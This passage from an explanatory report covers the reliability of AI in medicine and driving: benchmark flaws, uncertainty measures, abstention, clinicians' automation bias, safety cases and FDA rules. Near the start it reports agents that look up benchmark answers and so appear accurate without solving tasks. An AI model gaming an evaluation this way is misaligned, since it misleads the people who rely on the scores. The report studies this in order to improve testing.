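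The team removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites that host copies. An agent that looks up an answer can appear accurate and consistent without solving the task. The audit also found faults that lowered scores, including missing software that made the agent fail every task involving one type of spreadsheet. GAIA scores from before the repairs could therefore be too high or too low.

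The software used to run a model can affect its performance as much as the model itself. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard includes CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored far better on it after the team switched to different agent software and corrected some grading errors, and the team then declared the benchmark solved. A hospital that buys the same model in a different product can't assume it will match the benchmark result.

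Developers can also fit their systems to a public test by trying many versions. Norman and colleagues recall a 2015 contest in which one team submitted 200 models to the scoring set, more than all the other entrants combined, and claimed a 10.2 per cent relative improvement over the previous best. Submitting more models tends to raise a team's best score by chance, even if none of them is a real improvement. If 200 systems each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and take a test of 1,000 questions, the best of them will score about 83.5 per cent on average, assuming their errors are independent.

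Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, with different names, formats and faults. For a medication test, a program could vary the patient's age, weight and kidney function and calculate the correct dose for each version. A system that had memorised the published version would gain little. This works where a rule determines the answer, but a clinician would have to check every new version of a case that depends on judgement.

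### Who writes the test

Norman and colleagues propose that hallucination benchmarks be repeatable, open and built with experts from the start. Repeatable tests would let developers measure their own progress without submitting every version to a public leaderboard. The researchers use "open" to mean that everyone can see the questions, code and scores.

The researchers' call for experts draws on their own trial of 64 questions about medicine and voting procedures. A political consultant helped write the voting questions and answers from the start, but the researchers later realized they had brought in a physician too late for the medical ones.

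Their definition of a hallucination would produce different counts from definitions used elsewhere. They count any statement made without qualifying language that an expert judges to be incoherent, false or unverified. A true statement with no adequate source therefore counts as a hallucination, but a false one that begins "this could be a sign of" may not. A clinic should count unsourced true statements and hedged false ones separately, because a missing source mainly makes an answer harder to check, while a patient can act on a false statement even if it is hedged.

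Openness also conflicts with keeping the answers out of training data. The NOHARM team compromised by keeping most of its cases private. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does something similar with AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots that it launched in December 2024. Developers can practise on a public set of prompts, but the official score comes from a hidden set. AILuminate tests whether a chatbot responds acceptably to hazardous requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. It doesn't measure whether the chatbot's ordinary answers are true or consistent.

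The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a guide, AI 800-2, to running benchmarks on any subject. It sets out voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same group of researchers, the draft covers sensitivity to the wording of prompts and how to find bugs in a test. NIST also suggests publishing results for individual questions and transcripts of the runs, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

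The draft focuses on capability. It treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and it includes no recommendation to record a system's stated confidence. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs as a basic requirement and reliability as an objective in its own right. They are promoting their own measures, but they also point to NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk, in which being "valid and reliable" is the foundation of trustworthiness. That framework defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, which a single run can't show.

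One of their requests is that evaluators report how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and how much from differences between runs of the same task. This would distinguish the two agents that both succeed 80 per cent of the time. All of Agent A's variation comes from the tasks, so a developer can study the ones it fails. A list of difficult tasks would not help with Agent B, because all of its variation comes from differences between runs.

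## Letting the system abstain and having people check it

Differences between runs make a system less reliable, but they can also be a warning. If a model gives five different answers to the same question, software can withhold them and pass the case to a person. This protects a patient or passenger only if the warning appears when the output is wrong and the person then catches the error.

### Signals of doubt

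The confidence a model states is the easiest signal to obtain, but it is often a poor one. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as often unstable and uncalibrated in models that process images and text. For most agents in the Princeton tests, the agent's average success rate was a better guide than the confidence it stated for each task.

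Token probabilities can mislead too. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the example of Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, which answered D to a multiple-choice question when the right answer was B. Its probability for that token was so close to 1 that the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was zero. Yet five repeated runs gave D, A, B, D and C. (A token with a probability near 1 should come up almost every time, so the repeated runs presumably used settings that add randomness.)

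Semantic entropy measures this kind of disagreement in free text, where two answers can use different words but mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to detecting hallucinations in 2024. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps.

1. Ask the model the same question K times.
2. Use a second model to compare the answers, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
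3. Divide the size of each group by K to get its share, p.
4. Calculate H = −Σ p log p over the groups.

Suppose a model gives five answers about the dose of a blood thinner: "5 mg twice a day", "5 mg every 12 hours", "5 mg morning and evening", "10 mg a day in two equal doses" and "2.5 mg twice a day". The first four mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. Grouping them by wording would give five different answers and an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum for five runs. The entropy of Qwen's five letters is 1.92 bits.

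Five runs may take too long in a moving car. Huang and colleagues propose a measure that needs only one. It treats the values in the model's last layer as evidence for or against each possible output. Strong evidence on both sides counts as conflict, and a lack of evidence counts as ignorance. In their tests, hallucinations were associated with conflict and unfamiliar images with ignorance. They report relative improvements of up to 10.5 per cent over other methods at telling good outputs from bad ones. An improvement of that size would raise a discrimination score of 0.70 to about 0.77, so the measure could still miss many errors.

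In USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), Eren Aydemir of the truck maker Ford Otosan says that vehicle detection networks also tend to be overconfident in fog, in poor light and when something blocks the view. Rescaling the confidence values helped only a little. Running the network five times on the same image, with slight variations, was better at identifying difficult scenes. The team then trained the network on those scenes and improved its accuracy by 3 per cent. This shows that estimating uncertainty can help with training, but not that a truck could act on those estimates while driving.

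### Errors the model repeats

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero, the same as five identical right ones. A model that learned an outdated dose from thousands of documents may give that dose every time.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 58 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. TruthfulQA targets confident errors, so semantic entropy should do better on ordinary questions. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, scored between 77 and 92 per cent on the same test. But a hospital can use a probe only if it has access to the model's activations and enough marked answers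 to train the probe.

Rewording the question exposes some errors that repetition misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that at least one rewording corrects from those that persist under every wording. No amount of rephrasing will reveal the persistent ones. (The paper calls these "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues used that word for answers that vary arbitrarily, so a tool advertised as detecting confabulations may miss the persistent errors entirely.)

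*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports two further problems with entropy as a signal. On questions about citations, entropy was lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, so someone has to look up each reference. A firm "I don't know" also has low entropy, like a confident correct answer, so software has to identify refusals separately.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and wants the set to include the right diagnosis at least 90 per cent of the time. It gives each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave the right diagnosis. It then takes the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

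If that score is 0.8, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20 per cent. For a patient with probabilities of 55 per cent for appendicitis, 30 for a kidney stone and 15 for everything else, the set contains two diagnoses, so the tool passes the case to a doctor.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but it assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption can fail when a hospital installs a new scanner or faces an epidemic, or when a self-driving car drives in the first snow of winter.

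The 90 per cent is also an average over all patients. Suppose the tool gives a single diagnosis to 50 patients out of 100 and a longer list to the others. If the longer lists always contain the right diagnosis, all ten permitted misses could fall among the single diagnoses, making a fifth of them wrong. A hospital that acts only on single diagnoses therefore has to measure their error rate directly. With free text there is no fixed list of answers, and a set built from sampled answers can't include a right answer that the model never produces.

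### Choosing a threshold

Whichever signal a hospital uses, it has to decide how much doubt should make the system abstain. The table uses invented figures for a medication tool that receives 1,000 questions.

| Minimum confidence to answer | Answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers wrong | Passed to a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 0 |
| 50% | 900 | 90 | 10% | 100 |
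| 70% | 750 | 40 | 5.3% | 250 |
| 90% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |
| 99% | 200 | 8 | 4% | 800 |

A threshold of 50 per cent is well worth using, because sending the pharmacist 100 extra cases prevents 60 errors. Raising it from 70 to 90 per cent prevents another 30 errors but adds 250 cases. At five minutes a case, the pharmacist spends about 42 minutes for each additional error prevented, which is worthwhile if the error could kill someone but perhaps not if it is minor.

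At a threshold of 99 per cent, the tool withholds another 298 right answers and only two wrong ones. It still gives eight wrong answers, which it repeats with near certainty, and these now make up a larger share of the answers it gives.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* warns that a threshold set on one mix of questions won't transfer directly to another. A hospital should therefore set the threshold on some of its own cases and then test it on others.

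### Checking answers against documents

Evidence from outside the model can reveal an error in a confident answer. With retrieval, software searches a trusted collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. A reader or a second program can then compare the answer with those passages. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval with 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer.

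In the first round, three reviewers trained in oral surgery judged 150 answers from each system. A version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline hallucinated in 7.3 per cent of its answers. Three of the four models without retrieval had lower rates, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the lowest, at 1.3 per cent.

These rates don't show that retrieval causes hallucinations, because the systems used different underlying models. The reviewers also gave the GPT-5 system the highest accuracy score, 3.80 out of 5, compared with 2.63 for Mistral. An answer can be inaccurate without inventing anything if it is vague or incomplete.

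The team then ran each model with and without the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers without being told which model or condition had produced them.

| Hallucination rate | Reviewers, first round, no guideline | AI judge, no guideline | AI judge, with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.3% | 36% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.3% | 64% | 4% |
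| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 28% | 4% |

On average, retrieval reduced the rate from 42 to 4 per cent, and Vollmer and colleagues treat this result as replacing that of the first round. The written definitions of a hallucination were similar in both rounds, but in the second the human reviewers flagged nearly as many answers as the AI judge did, 16.5 per cent compared with 18.2, so they had probably been more lenient the first time. In 98.5 per cent of cases the reviewers could tell whether an answer had used the guideline, even with the citations removed, so the blinding failed. The AI judge may share some of their biases. Each of its percentages comes from only 50 answers, so a measured rate of 4 per cent is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14.

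Retrieval also raised accuracy by 0.64 points out of 5, mostly in the weaker models, and made answers easier for doctors to check. In the first round, the GPT-5 system cited the guideline in 89.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 6.0 to 25.3 per cent for the models without retrieval. In the second round, answers averaged 264 words with retrieval and 484 without it.

The search found the right section 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave DeepSeek that section directly, the judge found no hallucinations. But the reference answers came from the same 2021 guideline, so the test can't show what happens when the guideline is out of date.

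### Fallback manoeuvres

A note-writing tool can abstain with little downside. If the dose is unclear in the recording, the tool can write "dose unclear" and link to that moment in the audio so the doctor can fill it in. The tool must mark the gap, though, because silently omitting a doubtful dose instead of inventing one is still an error.

When a system is driving a car, carrying on is as much a decision as braking. If it can't rely on its normal plan, it needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as slowing down, pulling onto the hard shoulder or stopping in its lane. Under UN Regulation 157, a motorway system normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop the car by itself. At 70 miles an hour, the car covers about 310 metres in that time, and another 120 if it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so the system has to keep driving safely for more than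 400 metres after reporting doubt.

A fallback can also be the wrong action, as when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. Staying still would have been safer in that case, but it could be fatal on a motorway or a railway crossing.

False alarms are another problem. If a perception system checks ten video frames a second and wrongly flags one frame in 100,000 as uncertain, it raises a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If the car braked hard each time, it would do so thousands of times more often than the illustrative limit of once in 560,000 miles. Developers can instead make the car ease off the accelerator when the uncertainty is brief and stop only when it persists. This avoids most needless stops but delays necessary ones.

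### How many errors people catch

Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 100 harmful errors. If people catch 80 per cent of them, 20 get through, and if they catch half, 50 do. The catch rate may fall when a system can abstain, because abstention removes the errors that look doubtful and leaves the convincing ones. If abstention removes 60 of the 100 errors and people catch half of the remaining 40, 20 get through, the same number as when the system never abstains and people catch 80 per cent.

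The most encouraging evidence comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a study in a simulated intensive-care ward. In it, 38 doctors set doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors then saw recommendations, two of them unsafe, that supposedly came from an AI system. They stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting cases where a doctor asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to the same result.

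They also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. If 100 out of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who stopped them at these rates would stop 83 unsafe ones and about 2,870 safe ones, so only about one stop in 36 would prevent an unsafe treatment. Doctors who kept finding their objections unnecessary might well object less.

The simulation also made errors easier to catch than they would be on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and each had chosen a dose before seeing the recommendation.

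Other experiments found much more automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

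*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received advice without errors and scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. The other group, whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases, scored 73.3 per cent. If the errors affected only those three cases, the group scored about 62 per cent on them.

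The comparison group had correct AI advice, so part of the difference may come from losing useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study that avoids this problem. Among 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline.

A doctor may also miss an error because they would have made the same one. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, randomly assigned 260 difficult simulated consultations to take place with or without an AI assistant. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8 per cent of the doctors' first diagnoses matched the error, but so did 38.8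 per cent of those by doctors who never saw the suggestion. The difference between these two rates wasn't statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

Some doctors improve on bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical-care physicians received weak advice on complex cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the advice. So the physicians weren't just obeying the system, though these figures don't show how well they would have done without it.

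Reviewing a draft note also catches many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, cites evidence that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people checked notes made with speech recognition. In a simulation it describes, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note, or 90 minutes for a clinic of 20 patients. Busy doctors may not spend that long. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes and found that 41 per cent correct nearly all their notes, while 16 per cent correct a tenth or fewer. Some of those who correct few notes may have better software, but others may be missing errors.

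### Supervising drivers and remote staff

A supervising driver has to notice both a danger and the car's failure to respond to it. In the earlier example of a van cutting in on a dry road, the careful model driver could avoid a collision by about 4 metres. If a supervisor with the same reactions waited half a second to see whether the car would brake, they would use up another 5 metres and hit the van. With phantom braking, the car may slow sharply before the driver can override it.

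Supervising a car that usually drives well is also dull. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Supervisors are more useful against faults that recur or develop slowly, such as the traffic-cone car's mishandling of cyclists, which made its safety driver wary.

Remote staff do different jobs in different fleets. Ford Otosan is developing trucks that drive themselves on highways but that people control remotely in complex urban areas, according to USC Viterbi. Waymo's staff answer questions sent by the car. An answer that takes 30 seconds helps only if the car can safely wait that long, so cars with remote help still need a fallback manoeuvre.

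The remote worker can also be wrong, like the one who misinformed a Waymo car about a school bus in January 2026. To calculate an error rate, Waymo would need to count the questions its staff answer and check a sample of the answers against the recordings, because one wrong answer isn't enough to work it out.

Cars may also all request help at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 requests help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, which keeps about four workers busy. If every car starts requesting help every five minutes, the fleet needs 100 workers. An operator that sets its staffing by the average number of requests will have too few workers when its cars are most uncertain.

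### What raises the catch rate

Training alone doesn't solve the problem, since every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of instruction that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Explanations don't reliably help either. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 doctors, who looked at the AI screen more when a recommendation was unsafe, but didn't look more at its explanations or return to the patient's chart. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can even increase trust in wrong advice.

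Warnings about a particular case have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. They received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average judgement of three different language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. A wrong answer that all three models accept would get a green light, which could make a doctor less likely to question it.

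People defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, so designers can also make checking quicker. A scribe could link each dose in a note to the moment in the recording when someone said it, and a guideline tool could show the cited paragraph beside its answer. Asking doctors to record their own decision first, as Festor and colleagues did, gives them something to compare the advice with. Their study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much recording a decision first helped.

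Junior doctors in the simulation asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent. Juniors stopped or escalated about as many unsafe recommendations as seniors did, but a hospital can rely on this only if someone senior is available at night. A robotaxi operator could require a second worker to confirm any answer that allows a car to pass a stopped school bus. The car would wait a little longer, but one person's mistake could no longer send it past the bus.

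A hospital can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors in drafts for simulated patients and counting how many of them staff correct. The drafts should arrive during ordinary shifts and contain few errors, because people who expect a test will look harder. If staff correct 40 of 50 planted errors, the measured rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 66 to 90 per cent. At those rates, about 10 to 34 of every 100 harmful errors would get through.

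## Deciding whether to rely on the system

A hospital deciding whether to use a medication tool needs more than the tool's results on test cases and the number of planted errors the staff caught. It has to combine those results into a safety case, a structured argument that the tool is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case consists of a main claim, the supporting claims it depends on, the evidence for each, and the doubts that remain.

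### A safety case for a medication tool

Suppose a hospital wants its ward doctors to use the tool for adult inpatients, with a pharmacist checking every answer before anyone acts on it. The main claim is that at most 1 question in 10,000 will lead to dangerous advice that nobody stops. Advice is "dangerous" if it could kill or permanently injure the patient. The results in the table are illustrative.

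| Supporting claim | Kind of evidence | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous | Scenario tests | No dangerous answers in 3,000 different cases | Reviewers may have missed some |
| Asking again, or in other words, doesn't make an answer dangerous | Repeated runs | No dangerous answers when testers ran 300 of the cases ten times each, half of them reworded | Ward staff may use abbreviations that nobody tried |
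| Pharmacists miss at most 9 per cent of dangerous answers | Human checks | They caught 96 of 100 planted errors | They may check less carefully after months without an error |
| Real questions resemble the test cases | Data from use | In a month of silent running, every question was of a type the tests had covered | A summer month has few winter infections |

The 1 in 1,000 comes from the rule of three. Multiplying it by the share of errors that pharmacists miss gives

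0.001 × 0.09 = 0.00009

or 0.9 in 10,000, just inside the limit. Both figures are 95 per cent bounds and either could be wrong, so the confidence in their product is only about 90 per cent. Relying on the pharmacists saves the hospital nine tenths of the 30,000 cases it would need if it tested the tool alone.

The multiplication assumes that pharmacists catch the tool's own errors as often as they caught the planted ones. Suppose the planted errors were wrong doses and drug interactions, which a pharmacist can find by reading the record. Suppose also that the tool gives 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, and that half of those answers come from kidney results that are out of date. The pharmacist sees the same old results on the same screen and so misses that half entirely:

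0.0005 × 1 + 0.0005 × 0.09 ≈ 0.00055

That is about 5.5 in 10,000, more than five times the limit, although every result in the table is still correct. The hospital could repair the case by making the tool decline to answer when the kidney result is more than two days old, and then testing that rule. But someone has to notice the assumption first. The team that built the tool wants the argument to succeed, so the hospital should ask an outsider to look for assumptions missing from the table.

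### Starting small

The doubts in a safety case are a reason to begin with narrow use. Delegates at SCAI, the Singapore conference, counted it as a sign of progress when AI systems gradually take on more scope, autonomy and operating time. In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) recommended a similar approach for medical AI, in which a new model would work under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car.

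For the medication tool, the stages could be as follows.

1. The tool runs silently beside the clinicians.
2. Doctors on one ward use it on weekdays, when a pharmacist is there to check every answer.
3. More wards use it, and then night staff, if pharmacists on those shifts also catch enough planted errors.

The hospital should write the stopping rules before the second stage starts. If it waits until a tool has given three dangerous answers, the people who spent a year installing the tool can usually find a reason to treat each answer as an exception.

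A stopping rule can be too strict or too lax. If the hospital stops the tool after four dangerous answers in the first 1,000, it has about a 2 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a tool that meets the limit of 1 in 1,000, and a nearly 75 per cent chance of stopping one that is five times as dangerous. Stopping after two would raise the chance of catching the worse tool to 96 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of stopping the acceptable one to 26 per cent. While the tool is on one ward, stopping it causes little disruption, so the stricter rule makes sense. The hospital should also stop the tool if a patient is injured, however few dangerous answers it has counted.

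Staff also need a way to report errors, including those they caught in time. A useful report contains the question, the answer, the record the tool used, what the doctor did and the software version. The commission wants manufacturers to be able to report declining performance and the public to be able to search for incidents involving a particular device, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Without shared reports, each hospital would have to discover the same fault for itself.

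### When the system changes

A developer can change a tool's behaviour without touching the model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to prompts, document search, safety filters and the user interface. Each affects different parts of the safety case. A new prompt requires new scenario tests and repeated runs. If a new screen hides the source of a dose behind an extra click, the earlier test results remain valid, but pharmacists may catch fewer errors.

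Reviewing all 3,000 cases again takes 250 hours at five minutes a case. Software can compare the new answers with the old ones and pass on only those whose meaning has changed. If 1 in 20 has changed, the review takes 12.5 hours, plus some time to check a sample of the answers the software marked as unchanged. The hospital should also add new cases each time so that the developer can't fit the tool to the old ones.

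The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets medical device manufacturers get certain updates, such as retraining, authorised in advance and then make them without a new application, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

Such a plan doesn't help if the manufacturer doesn't know about the change. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that many products rely on a model from another company, which may update it after the product's release. If that company replaces the model without telling anyone, the hospital will be using a different tool from the one that was tested.

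Suppose the hospital learns that this happened two months ago, and that pharmacists have since reviewed 400 answers and found none dangerous. Only those 400 count as direct evidence about the new model. The bound on dangerous answers rises from 0.1 to 0.75 per cent, and the bound on those that get past the pharmacists rises from 0.9 in 10,000 to about 7 in 10,000. The second bound also assumes that the new model's errors are as easy to spot as the old one's. The old results are still useful because a vendor's new model probably resembles its predecessor, but nobody can know how closely without testing it.

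The best protection is a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change. The hospital can also ask the tool the same 50 questions every night. An update that changes 1 answer in 20 would have about a 92 per cent chance of changing at least one of the 50 answers. Answers also vary without an update, so the hospital first has to measure how often that happens.

The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper in August 2026. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that manufacturers must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it, and that the agency asked how they could detect and respond to a vendor's updates. The FDA's paper also discusses letting a model's developer file information about the model with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the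 model for any use, and that device makers would still have to show that their devices are safe.

### Whether to deploy at all

Some critics think staging cannot make certain uses acceptable. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) argues that governments should keep generative AI out of all weapon control until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. Weapons have to work in very uncertain conditions, where she thinks these models are least reliable. The pace of combat also leaves supervisors too little time to check the models' output, and operators who receive many false reports under pressure may start accepting them all.

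Cummings adds that developers skipped the long testing that made earlier systems dependable. Military drones went through 30 years of development before their first deployment in 1995. Generative AI produced a commercial language model six years after the 2014 paper that she considers its founding work.

The hallucination rates she quotes, such as 28.6 per cent for GPT-4 in scientific writing, come from older models. But her argument about weapons doesn't depend on rates that high. When nobody can check an output and the harm is irreversible, even a rate of 1 per cent may be far too high.

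She extends the ban to "any safety-critical system", which she defines as any that could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. This is harder to defend because it would cover AI scribes and the decision aid in Kenya whose users made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. A hospital can't predict which prescription a tired doctor will get wrong either, but it manages that risk by knowing roughly how often errors happen and having a pharmacist check. Predicting individual hallucinations matters most where no such check is possible.

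Cummings acknowledges the objection that a ban would slow learning, since the extent of phantom braking became clear only on real roads. In response, she proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges where developers can expose safety-critical systems to real conditions and rare cases in a controlled way. Ranges would be better than simulation for testing cars and drones, but like any planned test, they can't fully replace cautious use in the real world.

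Cummings seems to take a softer position in her February 2026 paper, where she calls for strict governance and testing of AI-enabled weapons "rather than outright bans" because AI has so many civilian uses. The two positions are compatible if the ban applies only to generative AI, which she still considers highly unsuitable for weapons.

Developers argue for their systems by citing safety records and comparing the systems with what people would otherwise rely on. Waymo can cite far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on similar city streets. In medicine, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned the agency that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so it has an interest in lighter regulation, though its warning covered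 rules that were too loose as well as too strict.

Safety records make a strong case for relying on Waymo's cars on the streets where they have driven, but clinical AI has no comparable record. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. How clinical AI compares with people also depends on whether the patient could otherwise see a specialist in time.

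Others accept AI for limited tasks with human checks. Tase Oputu, president of the UK's Royal College of Pharmacy, said in response to the commission's report that AI should support professional judgement, not replace it. This is the best-supported position for the medication tool, because the hospital can measure both the tool's errors and the share that pharmacists catch, but it fails if the hospital assumes the checks work without measuring them. A tool can also go beyond its limited task. According to Mondaq's article, the FDA is considering how to assess a chatbot that starts by giving a patient general information and ends up advising them what to do, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such a tool any less directive.

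### The cost of waiting

Withholding a system that would reduce harm also hurts people. Suppose the hospital's doctors ask 100,000 medication questions a year, and 30 dangerous errors currently reach patients. If the safety case is right, the tool would reduce this to about 9, so each year of waiting for better evidence allows 21 avoidable errors. If the outdated kidney results invalidate the case, the tool would increase the number to about 55, or 25 more than now. (These figures treat the bounds as best estimates.) Using the tool on every ward immediately is the better choice only if the hospital is more than about 54 per cent sure that the case is right.

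A trial on a tenth of the wards for three months would cover 2,500 questions. Even if the case were wrong, the trial would add fewer than one dangerous error on average. But the hospital would learn little from counting dangerous errors, because it would expect 1.4 if the case were wrong and 0.2 if it were right. It could find the false assumption within days by comparing the kidney results the tool used on those wards with the laboratory's latest ones.

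### What US rules require

In the United States, the first legal question is whether the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by agency officials, explains the four conditions under which it doesn't.

- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
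- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and leaves the decision to that professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options fails the third condition. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has not intended to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets the other conditions.

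| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic to a doctor from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Regulates it as a device |
| Estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device, because the doctor may have no time to review the basis |
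| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take | Regulates it as a device |

A tool based on a language model can also escape regulation if it gives clinicians enough information to review its recommendations. The medication tool could therefore be used on wards without the FDA seeing any of its test results. The agency recommends that developers describe their data and validation results, but the presentation sets no minimum accuracy. The agency also has no specific recommendations for usability tests that would show whether clinicians can review the advice independently. So the exemption depends on clinicians' review, but nobody has to measure how well they catch bad advice, and doctors' ability to do so varied widely in experiments.

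Generative AI that counts as a medical device has no special rules yet. FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and it states that it doesn't communicate even proposed expectations. It suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Manufacturers would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results with evidence such as silent running or a clinical study.

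The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to make it. She also criticises the FDA's paper for not discussing how developers should set their pass marks, which arguably need settling first. The agency has not settled sample sizes either. It received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

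### What EU and UK rules require

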